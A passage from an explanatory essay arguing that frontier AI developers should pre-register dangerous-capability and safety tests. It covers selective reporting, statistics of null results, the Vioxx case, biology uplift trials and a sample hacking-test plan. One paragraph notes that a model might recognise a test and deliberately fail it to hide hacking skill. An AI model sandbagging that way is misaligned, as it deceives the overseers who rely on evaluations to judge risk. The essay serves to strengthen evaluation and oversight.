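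LMArena's reply, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, objects that the difference between the identical copies is ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, since each score has a margin of error of roughly ±20 points. But a company that is allowed to keep the better of two noisy scores benefits from the noise. If those are the usual 95% margins, the higher of two scores for identical copies would be about six points too high on average.

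The dispute over larger gains is harder to settle. Singh and colleagues simulated a company that tests many versions and keeps the best, but they report the gain as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena responds that the result depends on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers chose. It estimates a boost of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks toward zero as new votes come in. It argues that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that helping companies find their best model is good.

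The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues describe an unstated policy that favored a few companies. LMArena says its policy has been public since March 2024 and that any developer may test as many versions as its capacity allows. Both have an interest in the outcome, because many of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena depends on people trusting its rankings.

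Singh and colleagues and LMArena agree that companies can test many versions and that most of the scores stay private. LMArena promised that if a company had tested more than 10 versions at once, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had arrived. Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a company can test. Willison was disappointed that LMArena's initial response didn't address the unpublished scores, which he considered the most interesting point.

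New votes can correct a lucky score in the Arena, but a developer usually reports a biology test only once, so later data don't correct a lucky result. Outsiders could also expose the Llama 4 mismatch because LMArena held the scores and anyone could download the public model. Neither condition holds for internal safety tests of a private model. McCaslin and colleagues cite the Arena findings as a type of selective testing that might also affect safety results in the future.

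### What the safety reports leave out

For chemical and biological tests, there is at least a systematic count of what developers omit. Reed and colleagues used STREAM, the reporting template that McCaslin and colleagues proposed, to grade the spring 2025 model reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Usually two of the three analysts graded each test separately, then met with the third to settle disagreements. They sent their grades to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalizing them. All three analysts had also helped write STREAM, the standard they used to judge the reports.

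The three reports were chosen because they were among the most detailed available, but no test in the Gemini report met more than 5 of the 19 criteria that applied to it, even partly. The best-documented tests in the other two reports met 11 of 20 for o3 and 11 of 23 for Opus 4. The companies had not yet seen the template when they wrote the reports.

The companies left out different information. All three reported some version of the virology test, but only Google DeepMind gave labeled margins of error, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave scores for human experts. For 16 of 23 criteria, at least one company provided at least part of the information, so a developer could fill most of the gaps by copying a competitor.

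Seven criteria went unmet in all three reports. None of the companies gave a sample question, a full account of how it elicited the model's capabilities, or a concrete description of the results that would have changed its conclusion. The last two omissions matter most for detecting selection. Readers can't tell whether a low score reflects the model's limited ability or inadequate elicitation, and a developer can interpret almost any result as acceptable if it never said which results would not be.

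None of this proves that the companies hid unfavorable results. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may have withheld elicitation details because those details could help attackers or have commercial value. OpenAI had set indicative thresholds internally, and Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, but not how it would combine them into a judgment of risk. Reed and colleagues had the overall impression that model reports had become more detailed over time. They recommend that developers publicly register a set of results that would indicate higher risk than expected, while remaining free to revise their interpretation later.

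Reports by outside testers also have gaps. *Audit Cards* (2025) examined existing evaluation reports and found that most omitted the testers' backgrounds, conflicts of interest, and access to the model. Without these details, readers can't judge how free the testers were to look for problems.

### Conclusions without a stated reason

Even when companies publish results, they often don't explain why the results show that a model is safe. AI Lab Watch looked at biology and hacking tests by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and concluded that the reports mostly didn't support the companies' claims. OpenAI, for example, judged that o3 was close to its high-risk threshold for biology but had not crossed it. Yet o3 did well on one of the four biology tests in the report and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI didn't explain how it reached that conclusion from those scores,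 or which scores would have changed it.

The hacking tests raised similar questions. OpenAI ruled out dangerous ability partly because its models did not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level challenges, but it never defined sufficient success, and one of its systems had solved 70% of the challenges. Anthropic gave no figure for Claude Opus 4 on three simulated networks, reporting only that it did "generally" better than an earlier model, which had already broken into two of them. The review is milder on Google DeepMind, whose hacking scores were low enough to suggest that its models were not dangerous, although the company didn't publish its thresholds.

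The review is limited evidence of selection. It acknowledges that its examples of poor elicitation are cherry-picked, because public information doesn't allow a systematic analysis. Some of the examples are also evidence against concealment. For example, Google DeepMind recalculated its research score from 0.15 to 0.72, which made its own model look more capable and therefore more dangerous.

One example is closer to a moved threshold. In its report on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic wrote that it no longer considered its version of LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests, valid for ruling out dangerous ability. In its next major report, on Claude 4, it stated that its models were below the threshold on the test, without mentioning its earlier judgment. AI Lab Watch acknowledges that some unexplained changes of this kind may have good reasons. Readers could notice this one only because Anthropic had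 published its view of the test before the new scores existed.

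## Why is a test that finds no danger so easy to produce?

A drug company that wants approval has to show that its drug works, so a careless trial usually hurts the company. A trial with too few patients or too low a dose can miss a real benefit. An AI developer arguing that a model is safe usually hopes to find no dangerous ability, or no difference from an older model, and a careless test makes that result more likely.

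The usual statistical rules don't correct for this because statisticians designed them mainly to stop researchers from claiming effects that don't exist. The rules treat "no effect" as the default and require strong evidence against it. In a safety test, that default is the conclusion the developer wants. A developer could register a small, weak test, follow the plan exactly, report everything, and still be almost certain of a reassuring result. A null result is informative only if the plan also commits the developer to enough trials, a stopping rule, a limit on how large a difference it will ignore, and a minimum elicitation effort.

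### How many clean answers are enough?

Suppose a developer sends a model n harmful requests and the model handles all of them safely. If the model's true rate of harmful answers is p, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no harmful answer is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a rate of 1% and 299 trials, that is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. So 299 clean trials rule out a harm rate of 1% at the 5% level, because a model with that rate would give at least one harmful answer in just over 95% of such tests.

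This calculation comes from *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, by Bandana Kaur of the security firm APIsec. The firm may benefit from more testing, but readers can check the figures with a calculator. Hanley and Lippman-Hand had already published the formula for doctors in 1983, in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Their shortcut, the "rule of three", is that if an event never occurs in n trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n.

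| True harm rate | Clean trials needed to rule it out at the 5% level | Chance that 520 trials find nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 59% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 95% |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 99.5% |

The last column uses 520 trials because AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. An AdvBench run with no harmful answers is good evidence against a harm rate of 1%, but poor evidence against a rate of 0.1%, which would still produce 1,000 harmful answers per million such requests.

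A clean run is even less useful for telling two low rates apart. Suppose a developer says new safeguards have halved a model's harm rate from 0.1% to 0.05%, and cites a clean run of 520 prompts as evidence. The chance of that result is 59% at the higher rate and 77% at the lower one. The ratio of the first to the second, called the likelihood ratio, is 0.77, where 1 would mean no evidence. A reader who started with even odds should be about 56% confident in the lower rate.

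Kaur also shows how to choose the number of trials based on the stakes. A regulator who considers releasing a dangerous model 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, and who starts from even odds, should require odds of 100 to 1 in favor of the lower harm rate before approving release. Reaching those odds takes 915 clean prompts when comparing a rate of 0.5% with 1%, and 9,204 when comparing 0.05% with 0.1%. For the rarest harms, no practical number of prompts is enough. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't double the odds in favor of safety if the harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur recommends that developers admit this in such cases and rely on other evidence.

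Comparing two models' harm rates takes more data than setting a limit on one model's rate. If one model's harm rate is 1% and another's is 0.5%, a test with 520 prompts per model has only a 23% chance of detecting the difference. Raising that chance, called the test's power, to 80% takes about 3,700 prompts per model. A developer that wanted to report "no significant increase in harm" could therefore get that result quite reliably by keeping the test small.

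These figures assume independent trials, but benchmarks often contain many rewordings of the same request. If each request appears in 25 versions and the answers to those versions are even slightly correlated (0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1), 520 prompts provide roughly as much information as 153 independent ones. A test with no failures then rules out only failure rates above about 2%.

The plan also has to define a trial. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an older model. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on four of the prompts. Users receive individual answers, though, and readers can't work out from that count how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful.

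### When to stop counting

The 299-trial rule works only if the developer decides on 299 trials beforehand and counts all of them. Suppose the developer treats every harmful answer as a technical fault, changes some minor setting, and restarts the count. With up to 3,000 prompts, a model with a true harm rate of 1% will produce 299 harmless answers in a row about 80% of the time. The developer could then describe those 299 prompts accurately in its model report. A registered stopping rule, which fixes when data collection ends and which data count, would make the restarts visible as deviations.

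A dispute over the painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, shows how much can depend on a cut-off date. Merck's VIGOR trial tested whether rofecoxib was easier on the stomach than an older drug, naproxen, in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis.

Merck had a precise stopping rule for stomach problems. According to Li's FDA review, *Statistical Reviewer Briefing Document for the Advisory Committee*, the trial would continue until patients had at least 120 confirmed ulcers, bleeds or perforations, including at least 40 serious ones, and the last patient had been in the trial for six months. Merck had raised the target from the original 95 events because the FDA wanted more evidence on serious cases, and Li accepted the change because the interim results had not prompted it.

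Merck's plan for analyzing heart problems was much less thorough. It specified 12 detailed safety analyses, including one of heart failure but none of heart attacks. Merck added a special section on heart and blood-vessel events to its report after many such events had occurred during the trial.

The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the VIGOR results in November 2000. Five years later, the journal's editors revealed that the authors had left out three heart attacks, all among patients on rofecoxib. *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005) said that at least two of the authors had known about them more than four months before publication. Merck replied that the heart attacks had happened after a "pre-specified cut-off date", according to the Canadian medical journal CMAJ.

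But it matters who specified that date and when. Thomas Schnitzer, one of the VIGOR authors, told Pharm Exec that the trial's independent safety board, not Merck, had set it during the study, after deciding that it needed to look at heart problems. On his account, "pre-specified" could mean only that the board chose the date before the final analysis, not before the trial.

The trial also counted stomach problems for longer than the article counted heart attacks. The published heart data covered an estimated 2,315 patient-years on rofecoxib, while the event rates in Li's review imply about 2,690 for the stomach results. In the extra period, patients on rofecoxib had three heart attacks and patients on naproxen had none.

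The omission changed the overall comparison modestly, reducing the number of heart attacks on rofecoxib from 20 to 17, against four on naproxen, and the relative risk from 5.00 to 4.25. It mattered more for the article's suggestion that the extra risk was limited to patients who should have been taking aspirin for their hearts. Among the other patients, the relative risk was 2.25 without the three omitted heart attacks and 3.00 with them, though both estimates are very uncertain. Curfman and colleagues called the article's distinction between the two groups misleading. According to the trade magazine MM&M, Merck said that the additional cases "did not materially change" the conclusions and that it had disclosed them to the FDA in 2000.

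The article's wording probably hid the danger more than the cut-off date did. *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* (Berman, 2021) points out that the article gave the stomach risk of rofecoxib relative to naproxen but reversed the comparison for heart attacks. It reported that naproxen had 0.2 times the heart attack risk of rofecoxib, rather than that rofecoxib had four or five times the risk of naproxen. The article also proposed, without evidence, that naproxen protected the heart. Merck withdrew rofecoxib in 2004 after finding that it doubled the risk of heart attack and stroke.

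A public, dated plan would have shown when the board set the cut-off for heart problems and that the cut-off for stomach problems was later. It could also have prevented the reversed comparison, but only if it had specified how to express the heart risk.

### What counts as no difference?

"We found no significant difference" can mean that two things are alike or that the test was too small to tell them apart. An equivalence margin, such as the two-point limit in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, distinguishes these cases by requiring the plausible range of the difference to fit inside it. A small test produces a wide range, so a developer that hopes to show "no difference" has a reason to run a larger test.

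OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) is an early example of a safety study without an agreed margin. OpenAI recruited 50 biology experts and 50 people with at least one university course in biology. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4, the company's leading model at the time. Participants researched five stages of creating a biological threat, and graders who did not know who had used the model scored the answers out of 10 for accuracy.

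Access to GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. Neither difference was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift".

Walsh (2024) reports in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that critics objected to a statistical correction that changed what counted as significant. Without it, they said, the results would have been significant.

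Researchers use such corrections because every extra comparison is another chance of a false alarm. OpenAI's five measures and two groups of participants allow at least ten comparisons, and a common correction requires each of the ten to meet a 0.5% significance level instead of 5%. The stricter threshold stops a company from advertising a lucky result in a drug trial, but in a safety study it makes it harder to conclude that a model is dangerous.

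So a correction can be standard and still favor the developer. If the developer registers the correction and the main comparison in advance, critics may still think the correction is too strict, but they can't suspect the developer of choosing it after seeing the scores. Using a margin would go further, because correcting for many comparisons would then work against the developer. The correction widens the plausible range of each difference, which makes it harder to fit that range inside the margin.

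OpenAI acknowledged that a study of 100 people could detect only very large effects and that nobody knew how large an effect would be meaningful. It also interpreted its results as a sign that GPT-4 might help experts find dangerous information. As a rough threshold, it counted how many participants scored at least 8 out of 10. More participants with GPT-4 than without it reached that score on almost every task, but again the differences were not statistically significant.

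The hard part of setting a margin is deciding how much extra help to a would-be attacker is tolerable, and statistics can't answer that.

### How hard did the testers try?

A margin and a large sample don't protect against weak elicitation. If the participants in a study use a model badly, they will do about as well as people without it, and a larger sample will only measure the lack of difference more precisely.

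Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can establish a minimum for what a model can do, but never a maximum. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that focuses on catastrophic risks from AI. One of their examples is the hacking test on which better elicitation raised a score from 5% to 100%. New software around the model raised the score to 71% on a single attempt, and repeated attempts accounted for the rest. Readers could not have known from the original 5% how much ability the testers had missed.

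For misuse by people, they accept in principle that testers need only be better than attackers at getting dangerous help out of the model, which is a more achievable standard. Testers can gain an advantage by using a version without safety training or by training the model further on the dangerous task. That advantage disappears if attackers steal the model or the developer publishes it.

The skill of the people using a model can matter more than access to it. Walsh describes a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which teams of three planned biological attacks, some with a chatbot and some without. Partway through, the researchers noticed that some teams were struggling to get past the chatbots' safeguards, so they added a team that had a lot of experience with language models. It scored almost twice as high as the comparable teams. Its members were also good at interpreting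 the scientific literature, so their skill with chatbots may not explain the whole gap. Still, a plan that specifies only that participants will have access to a model omits their skill, one of the biggest influences on the result.

A developer can commit to a minimum effort by specifying which version of the model it will test, which tools and how many tries it will allow, and how much training the users will get. Testers should be free to do more. But even a great deal of effort, measured in hours and tries, can fail to find a danger that exists.

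Kaur proposes checking the testers' effort with a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous ability. If the testers can't find the ability there, their failure to find it in a new model is little evidence that the new model lacks it. The check also has to measure how often the testers get harmful output from acceptable models. In one of Kaur's examples, a team of expert attackers gets harmful output from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed attempt by this team favors "safe" by 9 to 1. Favoring a harm rate of 0.05% over one of 0.1% by the same ratio would take about 4,400 prompts with no harmful output. If the team also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, a failed attempt favors "safe" by only 1.5 to 1. According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build models suitable as positive controls, but almost none report how often their testers succeed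 against them.

No pre-registered plan can stop a model from recognizing a test and behaving differently in it, for example by deliberately failing at hacking. Finding the skill in a positive control is less reassuring in this case, because the control may not have been hiding anything. Barnett and Thiergart note that extra training might bring out a hidden skill if people have examples to train the model on, but not if the skill goes beyond what people know.

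### 153 novices in a laboratory

A larger biology study was a registered trial, and its main result was null. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory. Seventy-seven could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 could use only the internet. The main measure was whether a participant completed three steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus.

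Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three. The difference was far from statistically significant.

The researchers registered the trial, including this main measure, before the participants started work. They registered the detailed analysis plan during or after the trial, but before the analysts learned who had used AI. This delay is a limited weakness, because the analysts could not have chosen methods that favored one group without knowing whose results were whose.

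They also changed some criteria. After the trial, but again before learning who was in which group, they cut the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original because of limits in the materials they had supplied. The paper reports this change and when it was made, whereas readers of the VIGOR article could not learn when the cut-off for heart attacks was set.

Registration settled which result was the main one, and this mattered because other results, unlike the main one, favored the AI group. In the cell task, 69% of the AI group and 55% of the internet group succeeded, a difference that narrowly missed significance. Among participants who attended nearly all the sessions, the figures were 80% and 63%, a significant difference. The AI group was also ahead on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, AI multiplied the chance of success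 on a typical task by an estimated 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Without a registered main measure, an author could have led with either "AI makes no difference" or "AI helps novices grow cells" and supported the claim with accurate figures.

But registration couldn't make the main result informative. Hong and colleagues had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, and about 75 people per group would have given the trial a 90% chance of detecting that difference. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group's success rate could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. At the top of the range, about 17% of novices with AI would succeed.

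The trial also tested only whether AI helps, not whether any help stays below a tolerable limit. If AI truly made no difference, researchers would need about 730 participants, by a standard approximation, for an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling of the success rate at the 5% significance level. Ruling out a 50% increase would take about 2,100. Such trials would be very expensive, so a realistic plan has to allow for an inconclusive result and specify what the developer will do if it gets one.

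The AI group had four hours of training in using the models, which also limits what the result can show. The models ran without some of their usual safeguards, which helped elicitation, but 40% of the group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, and developers have since released much more capable models.

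The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, was one of the trial's two funders. Each funder had a representative on the advisory board, which helped assess the risks of publication and authorized it. The funders had no authority over the trial's design. If the board had refused authorization, the registry entry would still have shown that the trial existed.

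## What would a registered plan for a frontier model contain?

A registered plan for a dangerous-capability test would name the model version, the tasks, the elicitation effort, the scoring method, the threshold, the decision that follows if the model crosses it, and the date of the report. Each of the main proposals covers only part of this list.

### From first goals to final report

In PREP-Eval, the most detailed proposal, Carro and colleagues divide an evaluation into six phases:

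1. The testers write down why they are running the evaluation and what would count as success.
2. They choose a method, such as a benchmark or a series of attempts to make the model misbehave, and specify how they will analyze the data.
3. They draw up a project plan, circulate it for comments, and register it (step 3.2).
4. They run a pilot, fix any problems, and collect the full data.
5. They look over the data, carry out the planned analysis, and test its assumptions.
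6. They draw conclusions, decide what to do next, and complete the registration with a final report that explains any deviations from the plan (step 6.4).

The two registration steps are the desirable minimum. Testers can register publicly, or privately with a review board or a trusted outside body. According to Carro and colleagues, a particular advantage of public registration is that outsiders can ask for changes to the plan. Someone who has secretly finished the study can't easily make those changes, so this possibility discourages people from registering work they have already done.

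Two of the steps leave room for selection. Testers may adjust the protocol after the pilot, and in phase 5 they may change the analysis plan after a first look at the data. They are supposed to document such changes, but a developer that has seen the scores can still choose the analysis that favors its model, which registration is meant to prevent. A stricter version would let testers check the data for faults, such as crashed runs, without seeing the scores. Similarly, the analysts in the 153-person biology trial chose their methods without knowing who had used AI.

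Carro and colleagues say that PREP-Eval is a poor fit when time is very short, when the work is purely exploratory, or when a test is routine and its methods and decision criteria are already standard. It applies less directly to studies of how much AI helps people with a task, and it probably doesn't cover everything a large developer has to do for a frontier model. They expect it to be most useful to small and medium-sized teams. They leave open how developers should use results to decide whether to deploy a model.

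These exceptions apply to much of frontier safety testing, which is often rushed and includes studies of human participants. Exempting routine tests makes sense if the plan is meant to make testers think, but less sense if it is meant to guard against selective presentation, because a developer can leave a routine test out of its report as easily as a new one. Routine tests also take the least work to register, since one standing plan could cover many models.

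### The details to write down

The most useful guide to wording the plan is a template by Michelle Vaccaro of MIT in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*. She designed it for behavioral experiments, in which researchers put AI models through economic games or moral dilemmas, but most of its fields also suit safety tests. Under the template, researchers give the exact model version, because a provider can change a model's behavior without renaming it. They copy out every prompt word for word and set limits on text, time and retries. If another AI model will score the answers, they name it and include its instructions. They also say how they will handle refusals and garbled answers.

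Under this template, researchers also disclose their pilot runs, including how many prompts they tried, which models they tested, and whether early results influenced the hypothesis. A researcher who registers the fifteenth prompt they tried hasn't necessarily done anything wrong, but that prompt may have been the first to produce the expected result. A developer could likewise try fifteen setups for a safety test and register the one in which the model seems least capable.

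Other proposals endorse registration in less detail. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects good practices for testing general-purpose AI (GPAI). According to Carro and colleagues, it recommends pre-registration as a gold standard but gives few details on how to do it.

The scheme in *Evaluation Cards* records whether testers registered a plan, but the plan itself and any record of pilot runs belong in a separate registry that a card can link to. In the roughly 102,000 published results that the project collected, 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% limit in about half the cases. A registered plan would at least put the settings on record.

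### A plan for one hacking test

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its next model can take over a well-defended company network without human help. This example and its numbers are invented.

| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version the developer intends to release, plus extra training that stops it from refusing. If the developer trains the model further before release, it repeats the test. |
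| Tasks | 80 simulated networks with automated defenses, built separately and never shown to the model. Another 20 networks are for practice. |
| Elicitation budget | At least ten working days for two engineers, on the practice networks only. They then freeze the setup that took over the most practice networks. In the test, the model gets five tries per network, with up to 24 hours for each. |
| Check on the setup | The same setup must first take over at least 8 of 10 easier networks that an older model has already beaten. |
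| Scorer | A program checks whether the model retrieved a secret file from the main server. |
| Main measure | The number of the 80 networks that the model takes over at least once |
| Missing results | The developer repeats a crashed try once. A network without five valid tries counts as taken over. |
| Threshold | Four networks |
| Decision | Below four, the developer may release the model with its usual safeguards against hacking. At four or more, it gives access only to vetted security firms until stronger safeguards pass a separate registered test. |
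| Earlier runs | A version from six weeks before took over 1 of the 20 practice networks. |
| Reporting date | 30 days after the last try or on the day of release, whichever comes first, whatever the result |

The developer chose 80 networks and a threshold of four takeovers because a model that can take over 10% of such networks would have only a 3.5% chance of staying below the threshold, while a model that can take over 2% would have a 92% chance.

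Suppose the model takes over five networks in the test, one of them on three tries and the others on one try each, for a total of seven successes in 400 tries. Without a plan, the developer could accurately report that the model failed in more than 98% of its attempts. Under the plan, the main measure is the number of networks taken over, and five is enough to cross the threshold. The true rate could be 10% or more, though this result doesn't prove it, and the developer agreed beforehand to restrict access if the test couldn't rule that out.

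The developer tunes its setup on separate networks because, as the AI Security Institute explains, testers who use the same tasks for tuning and testing can overestimate what the model can do. Weak tuning has the opposite effect, and readers can't judge the tuning from the final setup alone. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), therefore advises testers who refine a setup in rounds to record each change, the reason for it, and its effect on the results. The developer could file that log with its report, so that readers could see whether a low score might reflect weak tuning, for example because the engineers gave up after two failed prompts.

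Outsiders may still object that 10% is too lenient, or that the simulated networks are harder than real ones. Registration can't settle such disputes, but it lets people raise them before anyone knows which side the results will favor.

### Plans that branch

Testers can register a plan with branches, which deals with much of the common objection that a plan written in advance may test the wrong thing because nobody can foresee what a new model will do. In Vaccaro's example, researchers write that they will allow more text if a pilot yields less than 20% correct answers, and switch to harder questions from a backup set if it yields more than 90%. They have to write such rules before the pilot.

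The AI Security Institute tests models in similar tiers. It starts with automated tests, which take one to two weeks including quality checks and the report. If these suggest a worrying increase in ability, its staff spend another week or two on manual work, such as tailoring prompts to the model and devising new attacks. If the concern grows, outside experts may spend several weeks with the model. The institute doesn't yet know how often the quick tests miss an ability that the slow ones would find. A developer that registered this scheme would have to state in advance which score leads to the next tier. It could guard against misses by also sending a few randomly chosen low-scoring models through the slow tests.

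The developer might add a branch to the hacking plan for a model that takes over none of the practice networks. The developer would then also report how many steps of each attack the model completed, because a model that completes five of six steps is much closer to being dangerous than one that fails at the first.

Some unexpected results won't fit any branch of the plan. Testers can still explore them, but an exploratory finding shouldn't cancel a registered one. If the model crosses the threshold and the engineers then notice that it did so only on networks running old software, they can report this and register a new test of it, but the restrictions stay in place in the meantime.

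*Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity* (Rubin, 2024) argues that if researchers may deviate from their plans, registering them doesn't help readers judge how severe a test was. This is a problem for a protocol such as PREP-Eval, which permits any deviation that the testers can explain clearly, since a motivated developer can explain almost anything. Branches written into the plan are less of a problem, because they leave the developer no choice to make when the result arrives. For unplanned changes, the protocol could require the developer to state which results it had already seen and to report the original analysis next to the new one. Readers who distrusted the reason for a change could then rely on the original analysis.

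### When a run costs a dollar

John Horton and two co-authors, who use language models as stand-ins for people in economic experiments, doubt that registration is worthwhile for such work. When a run costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, they write, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be." Vaccaro interprets them as arguing that registration suits traditional experiments because those are too expensive to repeat until researchers like the result.

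She replies that low cost makes registration more necessary. If another run costs almost nothing, researchers can keep trying until a setup works, and readers of the final paper won't know. She compares this to systematic reviews, in which medical researchers gather and combine existing studies. Anyone can redo such an analysis at little cost, but many in the field now support registering reviews in advance because researchers have so much freedom to choose which studies and outcomes to include.

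Vaccaro is right about the temptation, but cheap runs also make it easier to run a test secretly before registering it. Her template includes a signed statement that data collection hasn't begun, which makes the consequences worse for researchers who are caught, but she accepts that dishonest researchers can still lie.

Cheating would be harder if the tester registered the plan before the model existed. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers tune their setup on current models, register it, and then run it on the first suitable model released afterward. The plan has to define "suitable" precisely enough for an outsider to tell whether any new release qualifies.

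They tried this on two tasks with no effect to find. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020, all presumably written by humans, were by humans or AI. In the other, models compared people's food logs from two consecutive days and said which day had fewer calories. The later day had fewer calories about half the time. The researchers ran 20 models with 11 setups that varied the prompt and other settings. They counted a false finding whenever a model labeled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or picked the later day at least 53% of the time.

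| Test | False findings on one model | Gone on the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (74%) |
| Food logs | 44 | 32 (73%) |
| Both tasks, on the first model released after the researchers registered their own plan | 7 | 6 (86%) |

Chance explains some of this success. If a model's answers about the food logs were coin flips, about 31% of runs would reach the 53% line, and about 69% of those false findings would disappear on the next attempt. Removing lucky results is useful, but the figures are weaker evidence about deliberate tuning than they seem. When Thomas and colleagues looked at one company's models at a time, which is closer to a developer's situation, at least half of the false findings still disappeared, though the numbers were small.

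To get the full benefit of registration, a developer would have to register its safety test plan before it had a usable version of the model, so that it couldn't tune the setup to that model's quirks. It could still register a setup that makes every model look weak, for example by allowing very little time. Outsiders would also need some evidence of when the developer first had a usable version, because a company may have a model for months before releasing it.

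Vaccaro argues that published code reproduces only the final setup and leaves out the ones the researchers tried and dropped. This is a reply to some people's argument that publishing code is enough, since anyone can then repeat a cheap AI experiment. When the model is unreleased, outsiders can't repeat even the final setup.

### One plan out of 2,430

Even an honest plan describes just one way of running a test, and another reasonable plan might have given a different answer. Vaccaro shows how different with a simulation of anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift toward a number they have just seen. She asked whether language models do this too, and ran the experiment in every combination of the following:

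- nine models from three families;
- three kinds of instructions to the model;
- three distances between the number shown and a reasonable answer;
- three ways of introducing that number;
- five questions;
- two rules for extreme answers.

That makes 2,430 versions of the same experiment. She scored each one on an index where zero means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The results ranged from below zero, meaning the estimates moved away from the number, to above one. A researcher could have picked three models from different families that all showed humanlike anchoring and presented them as proof that the finding was robust.

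Vaccaro's remedy is to register the range of setups and a rule for combining the results, and then to report all of the results. The rule matters in a safety test because an average over many weak setups and one strong one would make a dangerous model look harmless, and an attacker needs only the strong one. The developer should therefore use the worst-case result for dangerous abilities.

The worst-case score can also be high by chance. If the developer of the hacking test ran all 80 networks with four setups and counted the highest score, a model with a true success rate of 2% in each setup could cross the threshold by chance up to 27% of the time, compared with 8% for a single setup. The plan therefore has the engineers compare setups on the practice networks and use only the best one in the test. A developer with more networks could instead run several setups in full and set the threshold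 to account for the added chance of crossing it.

### Writing the plan before the model arrives

Developers often test models in the last weeks before release, when nobody has time to draft a careful plan. Carro and colleagues say their protocol may do more harm than good when timelines are very short. The AI Security Institute instead deals with the time pressure by having its staff write their plans before they get the model.

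These positions are compatible, because planning takes just as long when it is done early but doesn't delay the release. A developer knows months ahead that it will test its next model for hacking and biological risks. It can register the tasks, the scoring and the threshold then, and add the exact model version once it exists. For elicitation, it needs to set only the budget and the rule for choosing a setup.

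The institute has also considered doing most of its testing on an earlier "proxy" that resembles the final model. This would relieve the time pressure, but the institute says that how to define a close enough resemblance is an open question. A developer that used a proxy would also need to register a rule for deciding whether it was close enough. Otherwise the developer could apply reassuring proxy results to the final model and dismiss alarming ones as out of date.

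### Keeping the tasks secret

A public plan for testing a model's ability to help with biological weapons could give useful ideas to someone who wanted to make such a weapon. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, a blog post about a registry for safety research, adds that leaving dangerous studies out could create gaps in the registry that point to them, and that a researcher who registers a study and then publishes nothing may reveal that the result was dangerous. The post concludes that such a registry is probably not worthwhile, mainly because it would need support from many researchers and might attract poor work.

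The hints matter less when developers test their own models. It is already well known that developers test whether their models can help with biological weapons. If a company registers such a test and then reports only that the model crossed the threshold, an attacker learns that the model might be worth misusing, but not how to misuse it. The company should also have restricted the model by then.

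Publishing test questions can also spoil the test, because developers may train later models on them, perhaps by accident. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that such models may score higher than they would on new questions, and notes that testers can reduce the risk by keeping the questions or answers private. A higher score makes a model look worse on a test of dangerous ability, which gives the developer a reason to avoid the problem, but it makes a model look better on a test of good behavior.

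Most of a plan can be public. In the hacking example, the developer could publish everything in the table and withhold only the files for the 100 networks. For a biology test, it might have to withhold the topics as well, but it could still publish the number of questions, the measure, the threshold, the decision and the reporting date.

The developer could deposit the secret part with an outside body that has the necessary security, such as a government institute. Staff there could read the plan, object if a threshold is far too high, and later check the report against the plan. But the developer has to trust them with its tests, and the public has to trust them to disclose any problems they find.

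### How to seal a plan

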